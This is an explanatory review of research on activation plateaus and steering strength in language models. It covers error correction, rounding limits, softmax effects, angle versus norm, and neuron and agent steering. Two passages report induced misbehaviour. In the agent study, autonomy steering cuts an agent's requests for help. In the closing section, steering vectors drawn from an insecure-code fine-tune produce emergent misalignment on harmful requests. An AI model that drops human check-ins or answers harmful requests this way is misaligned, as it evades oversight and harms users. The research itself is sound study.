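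The main test concerns mixtures of two directions. Let x and y be the distances the activation moves along each, as fractions of its length, and let x₁ and y₁ be the distances at which each direction alone breaks the plateau. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fit the boundary for mixtures with a superellipse:

(x/x₁)^p + (y/y₁)^p = 1

If p = 2, the boundary is a circle once each axis uses its own breaking distance as the unit. The model responds only to the overall length of the push, so the boundary's shape would not reveal which two directions the experimenter started from. If p is above 2, the boundary bulges outwards between the axes, towards a square. Mixtures of the two directions then need a longer push than either direction alone, so the original two stand out as directions to which the model is especially sensitive.

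By the formula, an equal mixture has to be 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as long as a push along one direction. This factor is 1 for p = 2, 1.05 for p = 2.3, 1.12 for p = 3 and 1.41 for a perfect square.

The table shows the exponents for Gemma-2-9B. The MELBO method searches for directions with the largest effect on later activations. Principal components are the directions along which activations vary most. The random-pair directions come from applying the difference-of-means method to prompts that share no concept, which makes them the strictest control.

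| Directions | Mean p | 95% interval | Median p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 | 2.30 |
| SAE features | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 | 2.19 |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 | 2.16 |
| Random pairs | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 | 2.02 |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 | 1.97 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 | 2.02 |

The difference-of-means directions covered 14 concepts such as gender and wealth, 10 natural languages and 9 programming languages. Their exponent was about 2.3 across six models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-1.7B. The mean stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 for every model, layer, threshold and output measure used. When the researchers gradually rotated the directions towards random ones, the exponent fell steadily from 2.4 to 2. The preference is consistent but slight. With an exponent of 2.3, an equal mixture has to go only about 5% further.

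The true preference may be stronger, because a difference of means probably only approximates the direction the model uses. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim checked this on a toy network whose features they knew. The network has two layers and 4 to 16 times as many features as neurons, and it removes noise from inputs with two active features. Pushes along the true features gave p between 3 and 3.4. Pushes along directions with a cosine of about 0.8 to the true ones gave 2.3 to 2.6, a range that includes the values from language models. The researchers acknowledge that the exact numbers are weak evidence about language models, because the toy network has random weights with only two fitted scale factors and an unusual activation function.

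### Error correction and other explanations

The proposed cause is error correction for features in superposition. A network that computes with such features has to keep interference between them from building up, which it could do by ignoring small movements along a feature's direction and responding to large ones. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call this feature-specific error correction.

The exponent p describes how much less a network responds to a push scattered across many features than to an equally long push along one. Suppose a push of length 1 spreads evenly over 100 perpendicular features, so that each receives 0.1. For p = 2, the squares sum to 100 × 0.1² = 1, the same as for a push of length 1 along a single feature. For p = 3, the cubes sum to only 0.1, so the scattered push has far less effect than the concentrated one. A response with p = 2 also can't have more special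 axes than the activation has dimensions, which is too few if the model stores more features than that.

The evidence is consistent with this account but does not establish it. A commenter on Heimersheim and Mendel's post argued that a model that behaves correctly and represents concepts as directions would show the same plateaus even without superposition. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim raise two other possible explanations. Models might learn a general robustness during training, or natural activations might lie on a curved surface, with later layers moving slightly displaced activations back onto it. Neither explanation would require error correction tied to particular feature directions.

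Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim regard an exponent p above 2 as necessary for a feature but not sufficient. In preliminary searches for directions with the largest p, they found some that did not otherwise behave like features. Heimersheim and Mendel had earlier found that pushes towards another real activation broke the plateau sooner than random pushes, but Heimersheim later suspected that the choice of random baseline explained much of the difference. The newer study's random-pair control reduces this concern, because its directions share the natural pattern of variation and still give an exponent close to 2.

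### Whether later layers undo a push

If layers correct errors, a perturbed activation should move back towards what it would have been without the perturbation. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues tested this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (*Detecting the Disturbance*, 2026). They added a concept vector at one layer and compared the activations at later layers with those from an undisturbed run. The cosine similarity between the two returned towards 1, and their difference along the injected direction shrank exponentially. The researchers conclude that the network actively weakens perturbations.

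The cosine similarity between the original and changed activations can rise, and the difference's coordinate along the injected direction can shrink, without any layer removing the difference. Activations grow longer with depth, so a difference of fixed length becomes relatively smaller. If an activation grows from 100 to 400 units while a perpendicular difference stays at 20, the cosine rises from 0.981 to 0.999. The coordinate along the injected direction can shrink because a layer rotates the difference into other directions without reducing its length.

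*Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), a study of merged models, measured the growth of the activation and the remaining difference separately. At the output, the difference was 1.1 to 3.1 times as large as the original displacement, while the activation had grown by a factor of 2.5 to 4.7. Relative to the activation, 26% to 53% of the earliest displacements remained, compared with 79% to 102% of the latest. The perturbed activation never rejoined its original path, but the difference was diluted as the activation grew. Dilution was only part of the explanation, because the remaining share also depended on the direction of the displacement, and one coordinate that the experimenters erased returned almost completely.

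An activation can therefore recover along chosen directions while remaining different in others. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports an experiment that turned a narrow part of the activation, closely tied to the model's next prediction, almost completely away from its original direction. By the second-to-last layer, that part had returned to within 0.19 to 1.72 degrees of its original direction in seven models of the standard design. Recovery was weaker in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their feed-forward units. In one of these, the remaining angle reached about 30 degrees on a more varied set of prompts.

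*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible mechanism. In five of seven model families, what one layer adds to the residual stream partly opposes what the previous layer added, with an average cosine of about −0.2. If the two additions are equally long, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of a layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion.

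This mechanism could weaken a push, but it is unlikely to create plateaus. GPT-2, where Heimersheim and Mendel found plateaus, doesn't have it, and neither does Phi, where Janiak and colleagues saw similar curves. A correction proportional to the push would also reduce the effects of all pushes by the same factor, whereas in a plateau, small pushes lose a larger share of their effect than big ones.

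### Very small pushes and rounding

Jaca, Török and Benedek (July 2026) found in *Chaos in reason* that the change in a model's activations grew almost exactly in proportion to the size of the push. It followed a power law with an exponent of 0.993 ± 0.007, where 1 would mean exact proportion. This seems at first to contradict the existence of plateaus.

However, proportional growth is compatible with a plateau. Any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough distance, and the exponent describes the curve's shape, not its steepness. In the ten-layer illustration above, a tiny push near A gives a change proportional to its size, but the constant of proportionality is only 0.001. To rule out a plateau, Jaca and colleagues would have had to compare the slope near the starting point with the slope much farther away.

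Jaca and colleagues' experiment also differs from the plateau studies in what it perturbs and measures. They added random vectors to token embeddings, the activations that enter the first layer, in a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. In their main experiments these vectors had lengths of only 0.00025 to 0.0005, whereas Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotate activations by up to tens of degrees. Jaca and colleagues fitted their exponent to distances between activations in the middle layers, before the distances shrank again in the last layers. They use "plateau" to mean that the distance stays roughly level from one middle layer to the next, not that the effect curve is flat.

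The generated text behaved more like a plateau. After a tiny perturbation, about 90% of pairs of runs first produced identical tokens and then separated abruptly. Jaca and colleagues always had the model choose the most probable token, so a change in the logits didn't affect the text until it made a different token the most probable. Measuring only the text can therefore produce an apparent plateau even where the logits respond smoothly.

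For the smallest pushes, the response stopped shrinking in proportion to the push and levelled off at a constant minimum. Jaca and colleagues attribute this to 16-bit arithmetic, which stores only certain values and rounds everything else to the nearest one. Between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring values are about 0.0005 (2⁻¹¹) apart. Rounding can erase a smaller change or enlarge it to a whole step, so the measured response no longer reflects the size of the push.

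Rounding in float16 sets a lower limit on useful intervention sizes. A push of length s, spread evenly over the 4,096 numbers of a Llama activation, changes each by s/64. If those numbers lie between 0.5 and 1, rounding erases the push when s is below about 0.016, because s/64 is then less than half the gap between stored values. The limit is higher for larger numbers because the gaps are wider. Between 64 and 128, they are 0.0625. In 32-bit arithmetic, the gaps are 8,192 times smaller. A backward pass finds the local slope without making a small change to the activation, so it avoids this limit, although its own calculations still involve rounding.

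### What a near-zero effect can mean

A near-zero effect from a small change does not show that the direction is irrelevant, because the activation may be on a plateau. In the ten-layer illustration, extrapolating from the slope at A to B gives an output change of only 0.001 of the distance between the two outputs, but the actual change is the whole distance. Rankings based on gradients can have the same error, because two directions with equally tiny slopes may have boundaries at very different distances. Such a plateau differs from saturation in attention only in that many layers can produce it together.

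Larger rotations towards such directions can change what the model writes. At layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim turned an activation 30 degrees towards their poverty direction. The model then continued a neutral sentence about meeting someone by describing a person too poor to buy food. After a 20-degree turn towards a female direction, it described a woman with earrings and an engagement ring.

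When a push along a chosen direction has little effect, comparing it with pushes of the same size in random directions helps interpret the result. If the random pushes also have little effect, the activation may still be on its plateau, and the test provides almost no evidence about the chosen direction. If the random pushes change the output and the chosen one does not, there is better reason to think the direction is unimportant for that prompt. On another prompt, the activation may start much closer to a boundary.

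## How the output changes as steering gets stronger

Once steering is strong enough to change the output, strengthening it further can reverse some of its effects while increasing others. For example, the probability of a word can rise and then fall while the probability of the concept it expresses keeps rising. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives such patterns from a simplified language model and tests them on eleven real ones.

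### The simplified model

The simplified model's vocabulary is divided into concepts that don't overlap, such as lower-case, upper-case and Greek letters. Each prompt contains tokens from only one concept, but the next token can come from any of them. In the training data, a token z follows prompts of its own concept with probability a, and all other prompts with a smaller probability b. The model has one activation for each prompt and multiplies it by a fixed matrix W to get the logits. Its predictions match the training data exactly.

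Taimeskhanov and colleagues acknowledge that real prompts mix concepts, and that abstract concepts rarely correspond to fixed sets of words. Their model also has no layers between the steered activation and the logits, so it cannot have activation plateaus. Its logits change in exact proportion to the steering strength α, and all the curvature comes from the softmax function that turns logits into probabilities.

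The steering vector v is the difference of means between q prompts from the target concept (the set P) and q other prompts (the set N). One quantity, which the researchers call the log-odds, determines how each token responds:

M(z) = (1/q) [Σ_P log p(z | prompt) − Σ_N log p(z | prompt)]

It compares how likely the token is after target prompts and after the others. A logit is a log-probability plus a constant shared by all tokens, so adding αv raises the logit of z by αM(z), apart from another shared constant. The softmax ignores shared constants, which gives the steered probability:

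p_α(z) = p(z) e^(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′) e^(αM(z′))

For tokens in the target concept, M is log(a/b), which is positive. For off-target tokens, M is negative if N includes prompts from their own concept and zero otherwise.

### Why most tokens rise and then fall

The slope of a token's probability is

dp_α(z)/dα = p_α(z) × (M(z) − M̄(α))

where M̄(α) is the average of M over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. A token gains probability while its M is above the average and loses it when its M is below. But steering shifts probability towards tokens with high M, so the average keeps rising, at a rate equal to the variance of M. It eventually overtakes every token except those with the highest M.

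The probability of most tokens therefore peaks at a single steering strength. The exceptions are the tokens with the highest M, whose probability keeps rising as steering gets stronger, and those with the lowest M, whose probability keeps falling. Off-target tokens peak at lower strengths than target tokens because their M is lower. A peak can also be at a negative strength, in which case any positive steering lowers the token's probability.

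For example, suppose the target concept is joy and the next token can only be "fine", "happy" or "ecstatic". Their probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 after neutral prompts, and 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 after joyful ones. Their M values are then log(1/3) = −1.10, log(4/3) = 0.29 and log 4 = 1.39. Steering on a neutral prompt gives these probabilities:

| Strength α | "fine" | "happy" | "ecstatic" | Both joyful tokens |
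|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

At α = 0 the average M is −0.43, so the local slope for "happy" is 0.3 × (0.29 + 0.43) = 0.22. The probability of "happy" peaks at 0.41 when α is about 0.8, and drops below its starting value when α is about 1.7. At α = 3 the finite effect is −0.20, while extrapolating the local slope gives +0.65. As in the earlier toy example, the local slope and the effect of strong steering have opposite signs.

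The effect of steering also depends on the starting prompt. On a joyful prompt, the average M is already 0.45, higher than the 0.29 for "happy", so even the weakest steering lowers the probability of "happy".

Small and large pushes would lead to the same conclusion if the output were measured as a logit difference. The logit of "happy" minus the logit of "fine" rises by 1.39 per unit of strength, however strong the steering. But the sign of the change depends on the comparison token, because the logit of "happy" minus the logit of "ecstatic" falls by 1.10 per unit.

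### The concept as a whole

Let F be the total probability of all tokens in a concept. In the simplified model,

dF/dα = F(1 − F) × (average M inside the concept − average M outside it)

F would follow the logistic curve, a symmetrical S, if the difference in brackets were constant. But the difference varies with steering strength (in the example, from 1.66 at zero towards 2.48), so the S can be lopsided. For the target concept, the difference is always positive, so F never falls, even when the probabilities of individual tokens such as "happy" do.

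A concept that starts out rare responds slowly at first because F is small. If F is 0.001 and the difference stays at 2, a strength of 1 raises F only to 0.007, but a strength of 4 raises it to 0.75. On a graph this looks like an activation plateau, although no layer is weakening the push. Plotting log(F/(1 − F)) instead distinguishes the two cases, because it rises in a straight line if the concept was merely rare and stays flat at first if the activation is on a plateau.

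Steering does not affect all off-target concepts in the same way. If all of a concept's tokens have a lower M than the rest of the vocabulary, its probability falls across the whole range of steering strengths. If none of its tokens has the highest or lowest M in the vocabulary, its probability goes to zero under very strong steering in either direction. In the paper's text, such a concept returns to its unsteered probability, but the limit formula and its proof give zero.

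Taimeskhanov and colleagues contrast these results with an earlier analysis that predicted no change in off-target concepts. They suggest that the results differ partly because the two analyses make different assumptions, and that experiments on generated text can miss changes in tokens too rare to appear in a sample.

### The cost in prediction accuracy

Steering also makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text. The usual measure is the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p for the tokens that actually come next. For small α, the loss increases by about

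½ α² × (variance of M, averaged over prompts)

The change in loss has no linear term in α because the model's predictions already match the data, so the loss is at a minimum. When steering is weak, doubling its strength therefore doubles the increase in the probability of joy but quadruples the increase in loss. In the example, on a neutral prompt, strengths of 0.1 and 0.2 raise the probability by 0.04 and 0.08, and the loss by 0.004 and 0.016. As with KL divergence, the slope at zero strength is zero, so the gradient of the loss cannot show which directions matter.

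Taimeskhanov and colleagues' conclusion that steering necessarily harms overall performance depends on their assumption of perfect training. If a model predicts the test text imperfectly, its loss may have a nonzero slope at zero steering, and then a small push one way or the other would lower the loss slightly.

### Why very strong steering makes the prompt irrelevant

In the simplified model, very strong steering gives all the probability to the tokens with the highest M. Real transformers behave differently because they normalize activations. If h is the activation at the steered layer, the final activation is h + αv + R(α), where R(α) is the sum of what the later layers add. Since each of these layers rescales its input, R(α) stays bounded however large α becomes, and αv eventually dominates. A last normalization, LN, then removes the length of αv before the matrix W produces the logits:

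logits → W · LN(v) as α → +∞, and W · LN(−v) as α → −∞

In the limit of strong steering, the output no longer depends on the prompt's activation h, so every prompt leads to the same next-token probabilities. The proof assumes steering at every token of the prompt, which also gives the later layers nearly the same input for every prompt. The output may therefore stop depending on the prompt well before the logits reach their limit. Because the logits stay finite, several tokens can share the probability, and the loss levels off.

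The table shows how normalization bends the effect curve for pushes perpendicular to the activation. Its last column gives the coordinate along the push after rescaling the result to length 1.

| Push ÷ activation length | Turn | New length ÷ old length | Coordinate after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 11° | 1.02 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 45° | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 72° | 3.16 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 84° | 10.05 | 1.00 |

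The coordinate first grows almost in proportion to steering strength, then levels off. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured curves of this shape in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B. For each question, they measured the difference in log-probability between two matched answers, one that expressed the concept and one that expressed its opposite. The probability of giving either answer, rather than some other text, was highest near zero strength and fell as steering got stronger in either direction.

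Xu and colleagues attribute the bend to activations leaving the region that the model learned to handle in training. Their formula based on this idea fits most of the curves with R² above 0.95, but it has nine adjustable constants, so the close fit is weak evidence for the explanation. Normalization alone would also produce a similar bend.

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports a related breakdown. The probability of the target behaviour followed an S-shaped curve at moderate strengths but drifted towards chance at very high strengths, even when the prompt was very long. We would expect this drift if the prompt had stopped influencing the output. The drift also departs from the simplified model, in which the target concept never declines.

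### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their predictions on models from the GPT, Gemma, Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, with 9 million to 8 billion parameters. They steered towards 12 concepts, including joy, evil, lying and mathematics. They computed each steering vector from 500 texts that expressed the concept and 500 unrelated ones, and steered at every token of the prompt.

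To test the predictions about single tokens, the researchers plotted how the probabilities of the eight most likely tokens at α = 200 changed with steering strength. Most peaked at a lower strength and then fell, while a few rose throughout. When the researchers steered middle or late layers, these tokens were usually related to the concept, such as "laughter" for joy and "algebra" for mathematics. Steering early layers gave fewer related tokens. Choosing tokens that are still likely at the highest strength leaves out most unrelated ones, so these plots are a poor test of whether unrelated tokens peak earlier.

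The researchers also report that the tokens that become most likely at high strength have the most extreme log-odds when steering is applied at the final layer, but generally not when it is applied at an intermediate layer. This makes sense because only steering at the final layer matches the simplified model in having no later layers to transform the intervention.

The target concept followed an S-shaped curve less consistently. At each strength, the researchers generated 32 continuations of each of 12 prompts and asked another model, Gemma 3 12B, whether the concept was present. Most of the curves were S-shaped, but they were erratic in early layers, less consistent in Llama 2, and less clearly S-shaped for lying than for joy. In some cases, punctuation marks became the most likely tokens, and the text degenerated before the concept appeared.

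As steering towards evil got stronger in Gemma 3 1B, the measured presence of evil rose, dipped and rose again. Part of this irregularity came from the judge that scored the outputs. The first rise came from words such as "cold" and "sad", which the judge counted as evil, and giving it stricter instructions removed most of that rise. A curve that appears to reverse can reflect a flaw in the measurement rather than the model's response to steering.

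The loss, measured on a million tokens of web text, matched the theory best. In every model, it was lowest around zero steering strength, rose as steering got stronger in either direction, and levelled off at high strengths. Steering also lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

### Choosing a strength

From these results, Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive a two-step rule for choosing a strength:

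1. Find the largest strength α* before the output clearly degenerates, for example because a few tokens take nearly all the probability or the prompt stops mattering.
2. Between 0 and α*, choose the strength at which the concept is most present without raising the loss by more than a set amount.

The rule narrows the search, but researchers still need to take measurements because collapse begins at different strengths in different experiments. If the concept's probability never falls in this range, as in the simplified model, the second step means choosing the largest strength that the loss limit allows. The square law gives a first guess at that strength. For example, if a strength of 1 raises the loss by 0.01 and the limit is an increase of 0.04, the guess is 2. The researcher should check this guess because the law holds only near zero.

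A single steering strength also works better for some prompts than for others, because each token's peak depends on the prompt's starting probabilities. The researchers therefore suggest adapting the strength to the prompt.

### Separating angle from length

Adding a vector to an activation usually changes both its angle and its length, in proportions that depend on the size of the push. In the table above, a push of relative size 0.2 is almost a pure rotation, lengthening the activation by only 2%. Increasing the size from 3 to 10 rotates the activation only 13 degrees further but more than triples its length. Weak and strong pushes therefore differ in the kind of change they make as well as in size.

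*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* separates the two by setting them independently:

h′ = β‖h‖ (γd + √(1 − γ²) u)

Here d is the concept direction and u is the direction of the part of h perpendicular to d, both of length 1. The cosine γ sets the angle between the new activation and d, and β multiplies the original length. If c is the original cosine, additive steering reaches the same angle with a push of length

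‖h‖ (γ√(1 − c²)/√(1 − γ²) − c)

This length varies from token to token, so a fixed coefficient produces different angles for different tokens. The push also grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

The paper steers seven models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, towards truthfulness, positive sentiment and non-toxic language, always intervening three quarters of the way through the network. The table shows averages over the models and four datasets. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, and the table gives it as a multiple of its unsteered value. The task score measures the intended behaviour in percentage points.

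| Cosine γ | Perplexity, original length | Perplexity, 20% longer | Task gain, original length | Task gain, 20% longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 | 3.5 | 4.8 |

Changing the angle affected both measures much more than changing the length did. Raising the cosine from 0.3 to 0.5 at the original length added less than a point to the task score but made perplexity nearly five times as high. At a cosine of 0.7, about half the gain in the task score was gone.

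The activation's length mattered mainly after a large turn. At a cosine of 0.7, making the activation 20% longer gave the lowest perplexity in all 70 test runs, but perplexity was still 84 times its normal value, so the model was hardly usable. An even longer activation could do better, since 20% was the largest increase tested.

*A Geometric Account* suggests that a longer activation leaves more room for information other than the steered concept. Alternatively, later layers may respond to the distorted input by adding vectors that do further damage, and these vectors would change the direction of a longer activation less. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

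Other comparisons in the paper make length look less important. After ordinary additive steering, shrinking each activation back to its original length hardly changed the results. At high strengths, turning every activation by the same angle led to much higher perplexity than adding a fixed vector and then restoring the length, even though both methods preserved length and reached the same average cosine. The average angle therefore doesn't fully describe an intervention's size, because how the turns vary across tokens also affects the output.

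### Equal-sized changes in angle and length

In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) compared changing an activation's angle with changing its length, where both changes moved the activation the same distance. In eight consecutive middle layers of Pythia-410M, they either rotated each activation towards a random perpendicular direction or made it longer or shorter. The activations were typically 15 to 25 units long. The table gives the resulting increases in loss, and the ratio of the two increases in this model and in the larger Pythia-1.4B.

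| Distance moved | Loss from length change | Loss from rotation | Ratio | Ratio, Pythia-1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.368 | 42.9 | not reported |
| 2 | 0.042 | 0.983 | 23.2 | 56.8 |
| 5 | 0.700 | 3.757 | 5.4 | 24.4 |
| 10 | 3.262 | 7.061 | 2.2 | 6.0 |
| 20 | 5.433 | 7.750 | 1.4 | not reported |

Rotation did more damage than length changes at every distance, but the ratio between the two depended heavily on the distance. It fell from 23.2 at distance 2 to 5.4 at distance 5, because the damage from length changes grew 17-fold while the damage from rotation grew fourfold. At larger distances, rotation could do little further damage. A rotation of size 10 raised the loss from 4.1 to 11.2, already worse than guessing at random among Pythia's roughly 50,000 tokens (10.8).

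Slight changes in length did little damage, which is consistent with the fact that normalization rescales activations. However, matching the distances does not make the comparison with rotation fully even. At a distance of 5, rotation disturbed the final layer about three times as much as a length change did. The rotations were also in random directions, which may do different damage from a rotation towards a concept.

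The result reversed when Vardhan and Teja used a different output measure, testing whether the model preferred sentences with correct subject-verb agreement, such as "The dogs run" over "The dogs runs". At a distance of 5, length changes reduced the model's accuracy from 89.5% to 69.1%, while rotation reduced it only to 87.9%. This may be because rotation lowered the probabilities of both sentences in a pair by similar amounts, which raises the loss but leaves the preference intact.

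The pattern does not hold for all models. In OPT-1.3B, rotation again raised the loss more than length changes did, by a factor of 32.7 at a distance of 2. But in TinyLlama-1.1B, small length changes did about five times as much damage as rotations. Vardhan and Teja suspect the type of normalization is responsible, because TinyLlama uses RMSNorm while Pythia and OPT use LayerNorm. However, both types remove the activation's overall length, so this difference does not by itself explain the reversal. Llama, Qwen and Gemma models also use RMSNorm, so it is risky to apply the Pythia ratios to them.

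## Experiments in which a direction's apparent effect depends on strength

A researcher who tests a direction at only one strength may miss its effect, because the intervention may be too weak to change the output or so strong that the text becomes incoherent before the intended effect can appear. Researchers who varied the strength have found both errors, sometimes for the same direction.

### A neuron that turns addition into multiplication

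Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, steers models with single neurons. Each neuron in a feed-forward layer adds a multiple of its own fixed vector v to the residual stream, so Liu can push an activation r along v by adding t further copies of v. He measures strength relative to the activation's length:

g = t‖v‖ / ‖r‖

This is the relative size defined at the start. Liu calls the value of t at which g equals 1 the "budget", because the push is then as long as the activation.

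What matters to later layers is the alignment, the cosine of the angle between the steered activation and v. Most of these vectors are nearly perpendicular to the activation, so the activation and the push form the two short sides of a right triangle. By Pythagoras, the steered activation has length ‖r‖√(1 + g²). Its coordinate along v is g‖r‖, and dividing by the length gives

alignment = g / √(1 + g²)

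This formula gives the last column of the normalization table in the previous section. Measured alignments in six models matched the formula to two decimal places. This confirms the geometry but is not yet evidence about behaviour.

To study behaviour, Liu used neuron 13312 in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. He gave the model addition problems such as "3 + 4 =" and checked whether it wrote the sum or the product.

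| Alignment | Push ÷ activation length | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.3 | Below 0.31 | Sums |
| About 0.3 to 0.75 | 0.31 to 1.1 | Products, such as "3 × 4 = 12" |
| 0.75 to 0.84 | 1.1 to 1.5 | Text starts to break down |
| 0.90 | 2.1 | No products |

Testing only at an alignment of 0.2 would suggest that the neuron has nothing to do with the choice of operation, while testing only at 0.9 would suggest that it only damages the output. The sign also matters, because the model switches to multiplication only when pushed along −v.

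The result also depends on how much text the model writes. The product did not appear within the first six tokens at any of the 13 strengths, and it first appeared at eight tokens. Anyone who looked only at the next token would have found no switch at any strength.

Intervening on neuron 347 in layer 25 of Qwen3-4B makes the model answer English questions in Chinese. From an alignment of about 0.3 up to a collapse near 0.84, the answer is in Chinese from the first token. Weaker interventions take longer to act. At an alignment of 0.20, it took 96 tokens for half the answers to switch to Chinese, so a researcher who stopped after 20 tokens would report a higher threshold. Close to collapse, the model still writes Chinese characters but repeats itself, and a researcher who only counted Chinese characters would record this as a success.

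Liu compared each of the two neurons with ten random neurons from the same layer that had similar budgets. None of the random neurons produced the switch, so the two neurons' effects depend on their directions and not only on how far the activation is pushed.

### Where the output collapses

Liu measured the strength at which text collapses more generally by pushing along the vectors of 24 random neurons in each of six models. He counted text as collapsed when too few of its word pairs were distinct. In five Qwen and Llama models, this happened at an average of 1.37 to 1.65 times the budget. In Gemma-3-4B, the average was 0.31 times the budget, so a relative strength at which the arithmetic neuron only begins to work in Llama can be about enough to make Gemma's text collapse.

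Liu attributes Gemma's fragility to activations that get nearly all their length from a single dimension. If that dimension supplies 99% of an activation's squared length, the other dimensions together have only a tenth of the total length. A push of relative size 0.31 is then about three times as long as the rest of the activation, but it looks small because it is measured against the full length. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence from other models is weak. Phi-3.5 also has fairly concentrated activations but did not collapse until the relative size reached 1.38, and the correlation between concentration and collapse across eight models was not statistically significant.

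Individual neurons also vary considerably around these averages. Within each of the five Qwen and Llama models, the standard deviation between neurons was 29% to 37% of the mean. For Llama, with a mean of 1.46, that is about 0.4, so a particular neuron could easily collapse at 1.1 or 1.8. A researcher can use the budget to choose roughly which strengths to try, but still has to measure the collapse point.

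### What the gradient missed

In a pool of 61 neurons, the local gradient ranked the arithmetic neuron last. A similar ranking put the language neuron in the bottom few percent. Liu had found both neurons without gradients, by comparing neurons' values on contrasting prompts and then steering at several strengths.

Liu argues that such neurons push the activation in a direction that hardly affects the next token until later layers amplify it. This explanation is doubtful for the arithmetic neuron, because elsewhere in the same paper Liu describes it as acting directly along the direction that later layers read. The gradient was also taken of the next token's score, while the product appears only several tokens later, so part of the failure may come from the choice of output measure rather than from how small the push was.

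Liu tried to separate the two by scoring whole answers. The log-probability of the product minus that of the sum started at −3.5 and rose to about −0.4 as the intervention got stronger. It never became positive, even though the model wrote the product when it generated text freely. The score does not separate the two, because the products were usually longer than the sums, which lowers their log-probability at every strength.

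Curvature, the second-order term used to correct attribution patching, ranked the arithmetic neuron first in the pool of 61, but it failed to find similar neurons when Liu tried it on 200 neurons in two Qwen models. The neurons with the highest curvature, up to six times that of the arithmetic neuron, did not turn addition into multiplication, so a strongly curved response near zero need not lead to the behaviour a researcher is looking for.

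Liu limits his claim to gradients taken at the starting point. He did not test integrated gradients, which could detect an effect that begins partway along the path if the path is long enough and the right output measure is used.

### An agent that used fewer tools at a middle strength

As strength increases, steering Liu's two neurons first does nothing, then produces the intended effect, then causes collapse. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* reports less orderly curves. The study steered Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B as an agent with tools to run code, search the web, read and write files, and ask the user for help. It used vectors for five traits and ran 50 tasks without steering and under 35 steering conditions, for 1,800 runs in total.

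The curves had three shapes:

- **Rise, then collapse.** With the autonomy vector at a multiplier of 2, requests for help fell from 1.04 to 0.12 per task and other tool calls rose from 0.30 to 2.10. The effect was about the same at 3, and above 5 the agent made no tool calls at all. The deference vector had a similar curve with a narrower useful range.
- **Fall, then rise.** Without steering, the agent made no tool calls in 38% of tasks. With the vector for eagerness to use tools, this share went up to 58% at a multiplier of 2, then down to 26% at 3. The average number of calls at 3 was 4.26, compared with 1.34 without steering, and 88% of them were web searches.
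- **Suppression throughout.** Vectors for persistence and risk calibration reduced requests for help without leading the agent to do anything else instead, and stronger steering only made this worse.

The tool-use vector appears to discourage tool use at a multiplier of 2 and encourage it at 3, so researchers who each tested only one of these multipliers would reach opposite conclusions. The evidence for this reversal is weak, though. The rise from 38% to 58% is ten tasks out of 50, or about two standard errors. At 3, tool calls other than requests for help increased by 0.39 standard deviations, also about two standard errors. With 35 conditions, a few differences of that size would appear by chance. Each trait was also tested at only three main multipliers, which leaves the shape of any curve uncertain.

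The study has better evidence that direction affects collapse than the comparison of vector lengths discussed earlier. At a multiplier of 3, the tool-use push was 12.8 times the activation's root-mean-square (RMS) size and the deference push was 10.2 times. The agent still made tool calls in 74% of tasks under the tool-use push but collapsed completely under the smaller deference push. The pushes acted at different layers, 21 and 15, so direction may not be the only cause of this difference. If RMS refers to the typical size of one of the activation's 2,048 numbers, the pushes were only 0.28 and 0.23 times the length of the whole activation.

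A vector's effect can depend on which tokens the researcher applies it to, even when the layer and strength stay the same. At a multiplier of 2, the autonomy vector raised tool calls other than requests for help by 1.01 standard deviations when the researcher applied it to every token, but by 0.02 when the researcher applied it only to the tokens the model generated.

### Two causes of a low count

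The agent study uses the share of tasks without tool calls as a sign of collapse, but an agent also makes no tool calls when it answers directly. A study of harmful answers avoids this ambiguity by measuring coherence separately.

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave harmfully on unrelated requests, an effect called emergent misalignment. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether steering can produce this effect without changing the model's weights. They fine-tuned a copy of Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code, ran the copy and the original on the same programming requests, and used the average difference between their activations as the steering vector. They then added multiples of this vector to the original model's activations in layers 0 to 15.

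The steered model answered 313 harmful requests from a standard safety test. Another model scored each answer for coherence from 0 to 100, and a harmful answer counted as misaligned only if it scored above 50.

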